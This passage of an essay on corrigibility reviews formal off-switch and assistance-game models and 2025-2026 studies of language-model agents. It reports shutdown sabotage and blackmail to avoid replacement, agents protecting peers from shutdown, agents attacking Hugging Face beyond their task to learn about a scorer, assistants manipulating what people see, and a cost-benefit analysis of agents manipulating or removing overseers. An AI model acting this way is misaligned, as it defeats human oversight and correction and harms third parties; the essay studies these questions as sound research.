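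The threshold in this example is so low partly because Rob expects a bad booking to do little harm. If bad bookings lost 200 on average, booking outright would be worth only 20.5, and Rob would ask unless Alice was wrong about a third of the time or more. A robot that foresees serious harm has a fairly robust reason to ask. The reason is fragile when the robot doesn't foresee the harm, as in a case Neth borrows from Russell, where a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob thinks people would hardly mind an orange sky, he may go ahead, and nobody could then change the sky back.

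Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will be beneficial. They can prove a lot if they make strong assumptions about the machine and the person, but the results may not apply to any machine that people will build. If they weaken the assumptions to cover more machines, they can prove much less.

### When neither side sees everything

Alice might answer honestly and rationally but still not know enough to judge the proposal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rules of the original game, except that the machine and the person each see only part of the situation.

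If the person sees everything the machine sees, the two can do as well as possible with a machine that always waits for her decision. If the machine sees everything she sees, it never needs to wait, because it can work out what she would decide. Both results hold even if neither of them knows the whole truth.

Between these extremes, one would expect the machine to defer more as she learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and the machine has code that might do it. The machine can see whether the code is type A or type B. The person knows something about the version of her operating system, which the machine can't see. There are six equally likely combinations, and running the code has these payoffs:

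| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose first that she knows only the first digit of the version, and the machine always asks. She approves version 2, because either type gains 3. She refuses version 1, because its four possible cases average −0.75. The code runs in two of the six cases, for an overall average of 1, and no other pair of strategies does better. For instance, if the machine ran type A without asking, the average would fall to 5/6.

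Now suppose she knows the full version number. If the machine still always asks, she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6. The two do better if the machine runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. When it asks, she knows the code is type B, so she refuses on 1.0, which avoids the loss of 5, and approves on the other two versions. The code then runs in every case except the worst one, and the average rises to 4/3. The machine asks her half as often as before, even though she knows more.

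The machine asks only about type B so that its question signals the type to her. If it asked every time, she couldn't tell the two types apart. If the machine can also send her messages that convey everything it sees, it can always defer to her. But when the set of messages is limited, adding just one more can turn a machine that always waited into one that almost never does. And if she can tell the machine everything she knows, it never needs to wait for her. A machine that is good at getting information out of people therefore moves towards the case where it doesn't need their approval.

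She is better off in the example, with an average payoff of 4/3 instead of 1. Garber and colleagues prove that giving either player more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve. The machine's silence is a problem only if the payoffs leave out something she cares about. Garber and colleagues think this will often happen, because few formulas capture everything a person wants. If type A code also deleted her photographs and nobody had included that in the payoffs, she would have no chance to refuse it. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. It also assumes that asking her does not reduce the payoff, and it covers only a single decision.

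### Changing what the person sees

A person can correct a machine only based on what she observes, and a capable assistant may control much of that. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever have a reason to reduce what she can observe. They count an action as interference if the assistant could have had the same effect on the world while giving her more informative observations.

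Often the assistant has the opposite incentive. In one example, it installs software on a remote computer whose log is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log she won't run it, because the average payoff is −0.5. The best assistant switches the log on, so she sees any error and runs the experiment only when the software works. If she knows everything the assistant knows and plays her part as well as possible, the assistant never needs to interfere.

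The incentive changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose a person asks for a list of a program's available versions, and only the assistant knows which will work with her other software. It can hide versions but can't send her a message. If six are available and two would work, she has a one in three chance of picking a working version from the full list. The assistant helps her most by hiding the other four, and she can treat the shortened list as complete and pick either version.

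Whether this is a counterexample to the rule that information never hurts depends on how one describes the assistant's behaviour. Hiding a version removes information from the list, but if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't leave her with a less informative view. The assistant also doesn't need to hide anything if it can tell her which versions work, without penalty and in terms she understands.

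A second incentive for the assistant to alter what a person sees is that doing so can help it learn her preferences. For example, a person is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about the brand. The assistant will later have to choose a computer for her, but it has no information about either preference. Both of today's computers have ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only her brand preference. If the assistant alters the display so that one of them appears to have graphics processors, her choice will reveal her processor preference, which matters more.

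To see why this pays, suppose the right kind of processor is worth 10 to her and the right brand is worth 1. (These values are invented, and the later choice counts only the kind of processor.)

| What the assistant does | Her job now | Its later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the real options | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shows a false option | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the real options and asks her | 1 | 10 | 11 |

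With the false display, she has only an even chance of getting the brand she likes, but the assistant no longer has to guess later. Asking her directly is better still. Emmons and colleagues prove that the need to interfere disappears if she and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions. It also disappears if she uses her choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". They consider such a code implausible, since it would require an agreement in advance and she would have to ignore which computer she preferred.

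Asking is better than the false display by only 0.5, though, so if a question took up time worth more than that to her, the assistant would do better by altering the display. Emmons and colleagues have in mind cases like this, where an assistant has many decisions to make and constant questions would be a burden. The payoffs also don't include any dislike of being misled. If the assistant couldn't ask, and knew that she would mind being misled by more than 4.5, it would show her the real options.

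This system seeks human input but is clearly not corrigible, because it manipulates the person to get that input. She believes she has chosen a computer with graphics processors, but she hasn't. If the assistant controlled the screen on which she approved its plans, her approval might only answer a question she didn't know the assistant was asking.

The third incentive arises when people make more mistakes over small differences than over large ones. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. Neither she nor the assistant has any private information. The assistant can show her a long manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, she compares an average of 4 with 0 and, in the paper's model of human error, chooses correctly 98% of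 the time. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the right setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. Under this model, her expected payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

In the last part of the paper, a person chooses among products whose worth is the sum of two numbers, one she can see and one only the assistant may know. The assistant can hide a product to steer her away from it, but this also hides the number she would have seen. Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant had a stronger incentive to interfere when it had more private information.

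### Machines that defer only when alone

In the off-switch game, the robot knows that nothing else will happen while it waits for the person to decide. That may not be true when there are several machines. Agrawal and colleagues studied two agents under one overseer and found that each might defer when alone, but neither deferred when they were together.

In one example, a firm can run two advertising campaigns, and each agent controls one. An agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or ask a marketing manager, who knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have earned alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1.

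If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers to ask, though only just, since asking is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. The picture changes when the other campaign might run. The first number in each cell is what the first agent expects, and the second is what the second agent expects:

| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
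| First agent asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching, whether the second launches (−0.10 against −0.18) or asks (0.41 against 0.39). The second agent would be willing to ask if the first did, but it can predict that the first will launch, and then launching is better for it too (0.10 against 0.03). So both bypass the manager, although each would have preferred that both ask.

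The agents launch without asking because asking lets the manager run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. Each agent considers the difference its own campaign makes. If the second campaign is going ahead, launching the first adds 0.4 times the first campaign's profit and subtracts 0.4 times the second's. The first agent expects a gain of 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. Under the rule for uncertain robots and error-prone people, an agent with that variance defers only if the expected gain is 0.16 or less.

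If the total profit is just the sum of the two campaigns' profits, the problem disappears. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so the agent chooses as it would alone. But even a small interaction between the profits can bring the problem back. Suppose that running both campaigns earns a bonus of 0.15, and the first agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.40. Alone, it defers, because 0.40 is below the limit of 0.50. If the other campaign is going ahead, the first agent expects launching to add 0.55, so it launches.

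In the first example, each agent knows that the other disagrees with it but doesn't treat this as evidence, which is odd for a good learner. The example with the bonus doesn't depend on such disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. They suggest that agents that could talk or take turns might agree to ask. They consider such failures typical and report finding them under many ways of combining the agents' results.

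### Oversight as a cost

When any of these robots defers, it does so because a person's decision might save it from a mistake. The *settled* agents in Clark's argument expect that interventions will neither inform them nor catch their errors, so for them human oversight is only a risk. Suppose such an agent would achieve a value of 100 without interference, but there is a 10% chance of an intervention that would reduce this by 80. Its expected value is then 92. Making intervention less likely would raise that figure, by up to 8 if the chance fell to zero.

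Clark lists four things the agent might do:

1. comply and accept the loss,
2. make itself indispensable,
3. influence people so that they intervene less often, or
4. remove the people who can intervene.

He compares each of the others with compliance by

net gain = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*)

Here *q* is the chance of success, Δ is how much of the loss a success would recover, *c* is the cost of trying, and *p* is the chance of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. The last bracket compares the loss from that intervention, *d*′, with the loss the agent already expected, *d*.

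As an invented example, suppose an agent would lose 8 units of value by accepting correction. Trying to influence people would use up 1 unit and have an even chance of recovering 6. If people had a 10% chance of noticing and would then inflict a loss of 90 instead of 8, the attempt would be worth 3 − 1 − 8.2 = −6.2, and the agent would comply. If they had only a 1% chance of noticing, the attempt would be worth about 1.2, and the agent would try it. Removing people is a poor option for a machine that depends on them for electricity and hardware. If it would lose 30 units without these, it would end up 22 units worse off than if it complied, even if removing people used no resources and was certain to succeed. This dependence protects people less as machines become able to supply themselves.

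A goal of promoting human welfare prevents only some of this. An agent with that goal can't achieve it by killing everyone, but it may still gain by manipulating the few people who oversee it. Clark roughly assumes that there are 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, eliminating all of the overseers' welfare would lower the total by only about 2.5 parts in a million. He accepts that the argument fails if welfare includes people's control over how others govern them, because everyone would then lose welfare when the overseers lost their independence.

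An agent can also honestly reduce the chance of intervention by behaving well where people can see it. To distinguish this from what he calls capture, Clark asks whether the agent would gain from changing what overseers see without changing what it does. The assistant that altered its display to learn a preference is a difficult case for this test, because it did so for the person's benefit.

 

Clark calls his central claim "nearly analytic" once he has stated its conditions. That seems right, because an agent that expects only losses from intervention will prefer less of it. It is harder to say how many real systems are settled, and Clark acknowledges that this is contested.

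He accepts that the incentive he describes reverses for an agent that is truly uncertain about its goal. It can also reverse for an agent that is certain of its goal but expects to make mistakes in pursuing it. Suppose an intervention lowers the agent's score by 80 points when its plan was sound and raises it by 120 when the plan contained an error. If the agent believes that more than 40% of interventions would catch an error, it expects to score higher when people can intervene.

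An agent could cross that line as it becomes more competent, because it will expect fewer of its plans to contain errors that people would catch. If people don't become correspondingly more selective about when they intervene, the agent will consider a smaller share of their interventions useful, and will eventually expect oversight to hinder it more than help.

### Accepting correction without learning from it

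Some proposals avoid this problem by giving the agent a reason to accept correction that doesn't depend on what it learns from the correction. Clark notes that his argument doesn't apply to the agents Thornley wants to train, because they have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead proposes changing the agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates but otherwise pursues the original goal.

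If the conversion works as claimed, the agent's obedience no longer depends on Alice's error rate. It would accept her corrections even if she were right only half the time, and even after it had learned everything she could teach it. It would also accept her mistakes. In the hotel example with a 2% error rate, obeying her loses about 0.3 compared with booking outright, by Rob's own estimate. Designers who choose this approach accept such losses so that they can stop an agent whose estimates are wrong.

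After the conversion, Rob would stop when Alice told him to, but he would ask for her opinion only if the original goal made her answer useful. People would have to notice for themselves when he needed correcting.

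## What language-model agents do, 2025 to 2026

Language models may not follow the decision rules in these proofs, so researchers have to test how they behave. Most of the experiments use *agents*, which are language models connected to tools that let them run programs, edit files or send messages. Some studies test whether agents ask people when instructions are unclear, others whether they gather information without permission, and others whether they resist being stopped. An agent could do any one of these without the others.

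### Asking when instructions are unclear

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 reports of real software faults, each detailed enough for a programmer to fix the fault. The language model GPT-4o shortened each report to a vague summary, and six other models then tried to fix the faults. GPT-4o also played a user who had the full report and used it to answer the models' questions.

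The models almost never asked questions unless the instructions mentioned asking, even when the summary left out most of what they needed. When the researchers required them to ask, the models fixed up to 74% more faults than they had without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

The researchers then gave each model either a full report or a summary and let it decide whether to ask. This table gives the percentage of cases in which it asked:

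| Model | Summaries, told it may ask | Full reports, told it may ask | Summaries, told asking is critical | Full reports, told asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 comes close to asking questions when it needs to and not otherwise. Llama asks at roughly the same rate whether or not information is missing, and Deepseek asks less often when told that asking is critical.

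When they had to ask, the two Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 learned almost as much from four questions as Qwen did from six. Exploring the code first saves the user's time, but it also fits the argument that a machine has less reason to consult people when it can learn the same things elsewhere.

GPT-4o was probably more cooperative than a real user, and its summaries left out more detail than the vague reports people write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted questions only in the first three turns, and none of the six models is current.

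In most newer tests, models ask too few questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when a researcher asks them to judge it, but otherwise just answer it. Giving them retrieved documents makes them less likely to ask, whether or not the question is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which agents tended to invent missing details. *AmbiBench* (2026) found that agents operating a phone could ask questions but seldom did.

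An agent can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points during the work. On one set of tasks, agents that didn't know the goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when they learned it halfway through. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer.

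In 300 other sessions, agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, too late to help much if the goal was unclear. These sessions used different tasks from those behind the 40% and 78% figures, and some of the study's averages use as few as five cases.

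Evidence from everyday use is more encouraging, at least for one product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to get approval before acting 11% of the time.

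An agent that asked questions according to the value of information would show the same pattern if complex tasks left it more uncertain. But Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and a planning feature in the product may prompt some of them. Claude classified the sessions. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

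Training can improve how models ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only prompted either asked about everything or asked vague questions. They then trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability that a second, fixed model gave to the correct answer, with a bonus or penalty depending on whether the original query was ambiguous. Their 7-billion-parameter model did better on three sets of tests than the strongest rival method, which used a larger model.

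Giving these systems a task is therefore not enough to make them ask people for help, even when help would make them much more successful. The guarantees for machines that ask before an irreversible step would not apply to an agent that rarely asks.

### Gathering information without permission

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly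 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because a flaw in the test meant that no one could break into some of the target programs in the required way. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway. They believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked another company, Hugging Face, hoping to find out more about this check from its systems. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

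The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Attackers often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. They knew the attack was outside their assigned task, but this very rarely stopped them.

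Some of the agents' reasoning resembles a calculation of the value of information. One agent planned an experiment to learn how the scorer worked, then cancelled it. The agent was already more than 90% confident of what it needed to know, and it put the risk that the experiment would spoil its own result above 10%.

Other agents gave up their own chances of success so that the rest could learn something. One still had a large budget and at first objected that stopping early would forfeit its chance. It then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators couldn't determine how that attempt ended, but in several other cases agents ended or crashed their own runs while passing on information. Seeking information doesn't always give an agent a reason to keep running, because these agents expected to gain little by continuing and others could use what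 they found.

The incident is strong evidence that agents looking for information will sometimes ignore limits they understand, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens. METR studied only the agents that had found the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The AI agents that classified the motives ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. None of the investigators' seven questions was about how the agents would respond if a person told them to stop.

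### Responding to a shutdown

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, an independent laboratory. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) describes the first ones, in which Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

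Palisade then told the models in advance to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that o3 resisted in 7 of 100 runs with this instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test to find out why models resist, and published the results as *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

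| What the user told the model | When the shutdown came | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | During the task | 100% |
| Nothing about a shutdown | After the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

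These figures aren't comparable with Palisade's, because the DeepMind team counted any delay as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around before complying. The wording that gave priority to shutdown also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting in the DeepMind test.

In the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it reasoned that it had to finish its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

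Clearer instructions have not reduced resistance everywhere. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance mostly fell when Palisade tried its own stricter wording, but rose from 93% to 97% for xAI's Grok 4. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test, and it worked less well than their own wording.

Palisade also moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to a model. This made models more likely to resist, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

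In the discussion of the DeepMind post, a critic argues that resisting in order to finish a task is what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the reason to resist but doesn't remove it. One of the researchers replies that a goal from a prompt is much easier to override than one that a model carries from task to task. The critic seems right about the theory, which doesn't require a separate wish to survive. But the results support the researchers' narrower claim that this test gives little evidence of such a wish.

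Unfinished work doesn't explain every case. In an Anthropic experiment, models working for a fictional company discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. A commenter on the DeepMind post notes that most of them blackmailed him even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would share their goals. Some models doubted that the replacement would share them. A model that pursued only those goals and believed what it read would have lost nothing by being replaced. Chin reports that newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original version of this test.

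Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment by Dawn Song's team in which Gemini 3 Flash protected another model from shutdown. Gemini disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials if the two had worked well together before. The team had not stressed the importance of completing the task. By contrast, a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't emphasise goals.

 

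Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, 2026) ran a much larger test with more ordinary work. They inserted shutdown requests into records of agents doing software repairs, command-line tasks and real sessions with developers. Seven models received six kinds of request at ten points in each record, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

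The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% of those on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those in developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. In an earlier run without the signature check, its rate was 47.5%. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, failed in 23% of cases in that earlier run, but always complied on command-line tasks when it could check the signature.

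Some of that refusal was sensible caution. The researchers also hid shutdown requests in files that an agent would read during its work, and an agent should ignore requests it finds there. Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26.

On command-line tasks, the agents' most common explanation for their failures was that the request looked suspicious. In developer sessions, it was that the task came first. On software repairs, the agents gave no explanation for more than half of their failures. No named category covered a wish to learn something, although up to 17% of explanations fell under "other". A model assigned the categories, and Biyani and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reason may not be its actual motive.

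On software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a record to 1.2% near the end. On command-line tasks, it peaked around the middle. The position of a request in the record can't show how the amount left to learn affects resistance, because an agent near the end usually has less left to learn but is also closer to success, so it may lose more by stopping. The rise on software repairs therefore doesn't rule out information as the motive.

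### Why these results don't settle the argument

To test whether the chance to gain information makes agents resist correction, researchers need an agent that is uncertain about something important and could soon find out. They then have to try to stop the agent, and vary the value of what it would learn while keeping everything else the same.

In the studies of unclear instructions, the agent is uncertain and has a chance to learn, but nobody tries to stop it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were clearly seeking information, but there was no comparison group with nothing to learn. Palisade's test and DeepMind's version of it used very easy maths problems, so the models lost little from a shutdown except the chance to finish. When the DeepMind team delayed the shutdown until the models had submitted their answers, they removed the unfinished work and any reason to learn more at the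 same time.

Combining the studies doesn't show whether models that seek more input resist correction more, because the studies use different models and tasks. A model that asks many questions might be the one that stops most readily. *The Law of Stop* also lists limits of the shutdown studies: the dilemmas are artificial, models often suspect they are being tested, and nobody knows how often agents resist in real use.

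### An experiment that would test it

A suitable experiment could have an agent run a simulated factory and decide whether to launch a new process. Launching gains 100 points with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 100, as in the example explaining the value of information. Just before the agent decides, its operator sends a verified request to stop. The researchers vary what the agent is about to learn, and whether stopping ends the project or passes the decision and any test result to a colleague who will choose as the agent would have.

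| Situation when the request arrives | Expected loss if the project ends | Expected loss if a colleague takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 0 |
| A 60% reliable test is about to finish | 20 | 0 |
| A perfect test is about to finish | 60 | 0 |
| No test, but launching is certain to gain 60 | 60 | 0 |

The most important comparison is between the two tests. In both, the agent has done the same work and is waiting for a result, but only the perfect test could change its decision. Agents that resist merely to finish the task should resist equally often in both cases, while agents that resist because they would lose valuable information should resist more often when the perfect test is running, as the earlier calculation predicts.

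The certain gain of 60 distinguishes between two reasons for wanting information. An agent that wants information only to earn points should resist as often to keep the certain gain as to keep the perfect test, because it would lose 60 points either way. An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake should resist more often to keep the perfect test. It might also resist when a colleague is ready to take over, because it would never see the result.

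Researchers would first need to check that the agent understands what the tests are worth. They could offer to sell it each test in a separate run. It should pay up to 40 points for the perfect test and nothing for the 60% test. If it doesn't, the experiment can't show whether the value of information affects its response to a shutdown.

The wording of the stop request also matters, since compliance in DeepMind's test ranged from 7% to 100% depending on the wording. If nearly every agent complies or nearly every agent resists, there will be little difference to measure. Pilot runs could help find a wording that some agents obey and others resist. Placing the decision inside recorded sessions with real developers might make models less likely to suspect a test, because judges in the study by Biyani and colleagues found such scenarios harder to recognise as tests.

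The experiment would need about 9,100 runs per model, roughly the same as the 9,000 tests that Biyani and colleagues ran on each of theirs. If 2% of agents resist in one condition and 4% in another, researchers need about 1,140 runs of each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and there are eight combinations to test.

A second experiment could test whether agents accept correction because they learn from it what people want. The agent would prepare a report without knowing which of two versions its user prefers. In some runs, a reviewer who knows the user's preference reads the agent's plan and tells it to stop. In others, the agent learns that a random timer triggered the instruction to stop. Only the reviewer's instruction is evidence that the plan is wrong, so an agent that accepts correction in order to learn should comply with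 the reviewer more often.

The researchers could then repeat the runs but give the agent an archive of the user's old messages, from which it could work out the answer itself. If the objection about fully updated deference applies to these agents, they should ask the user less often and resist the reviewer more often when they have the archive.
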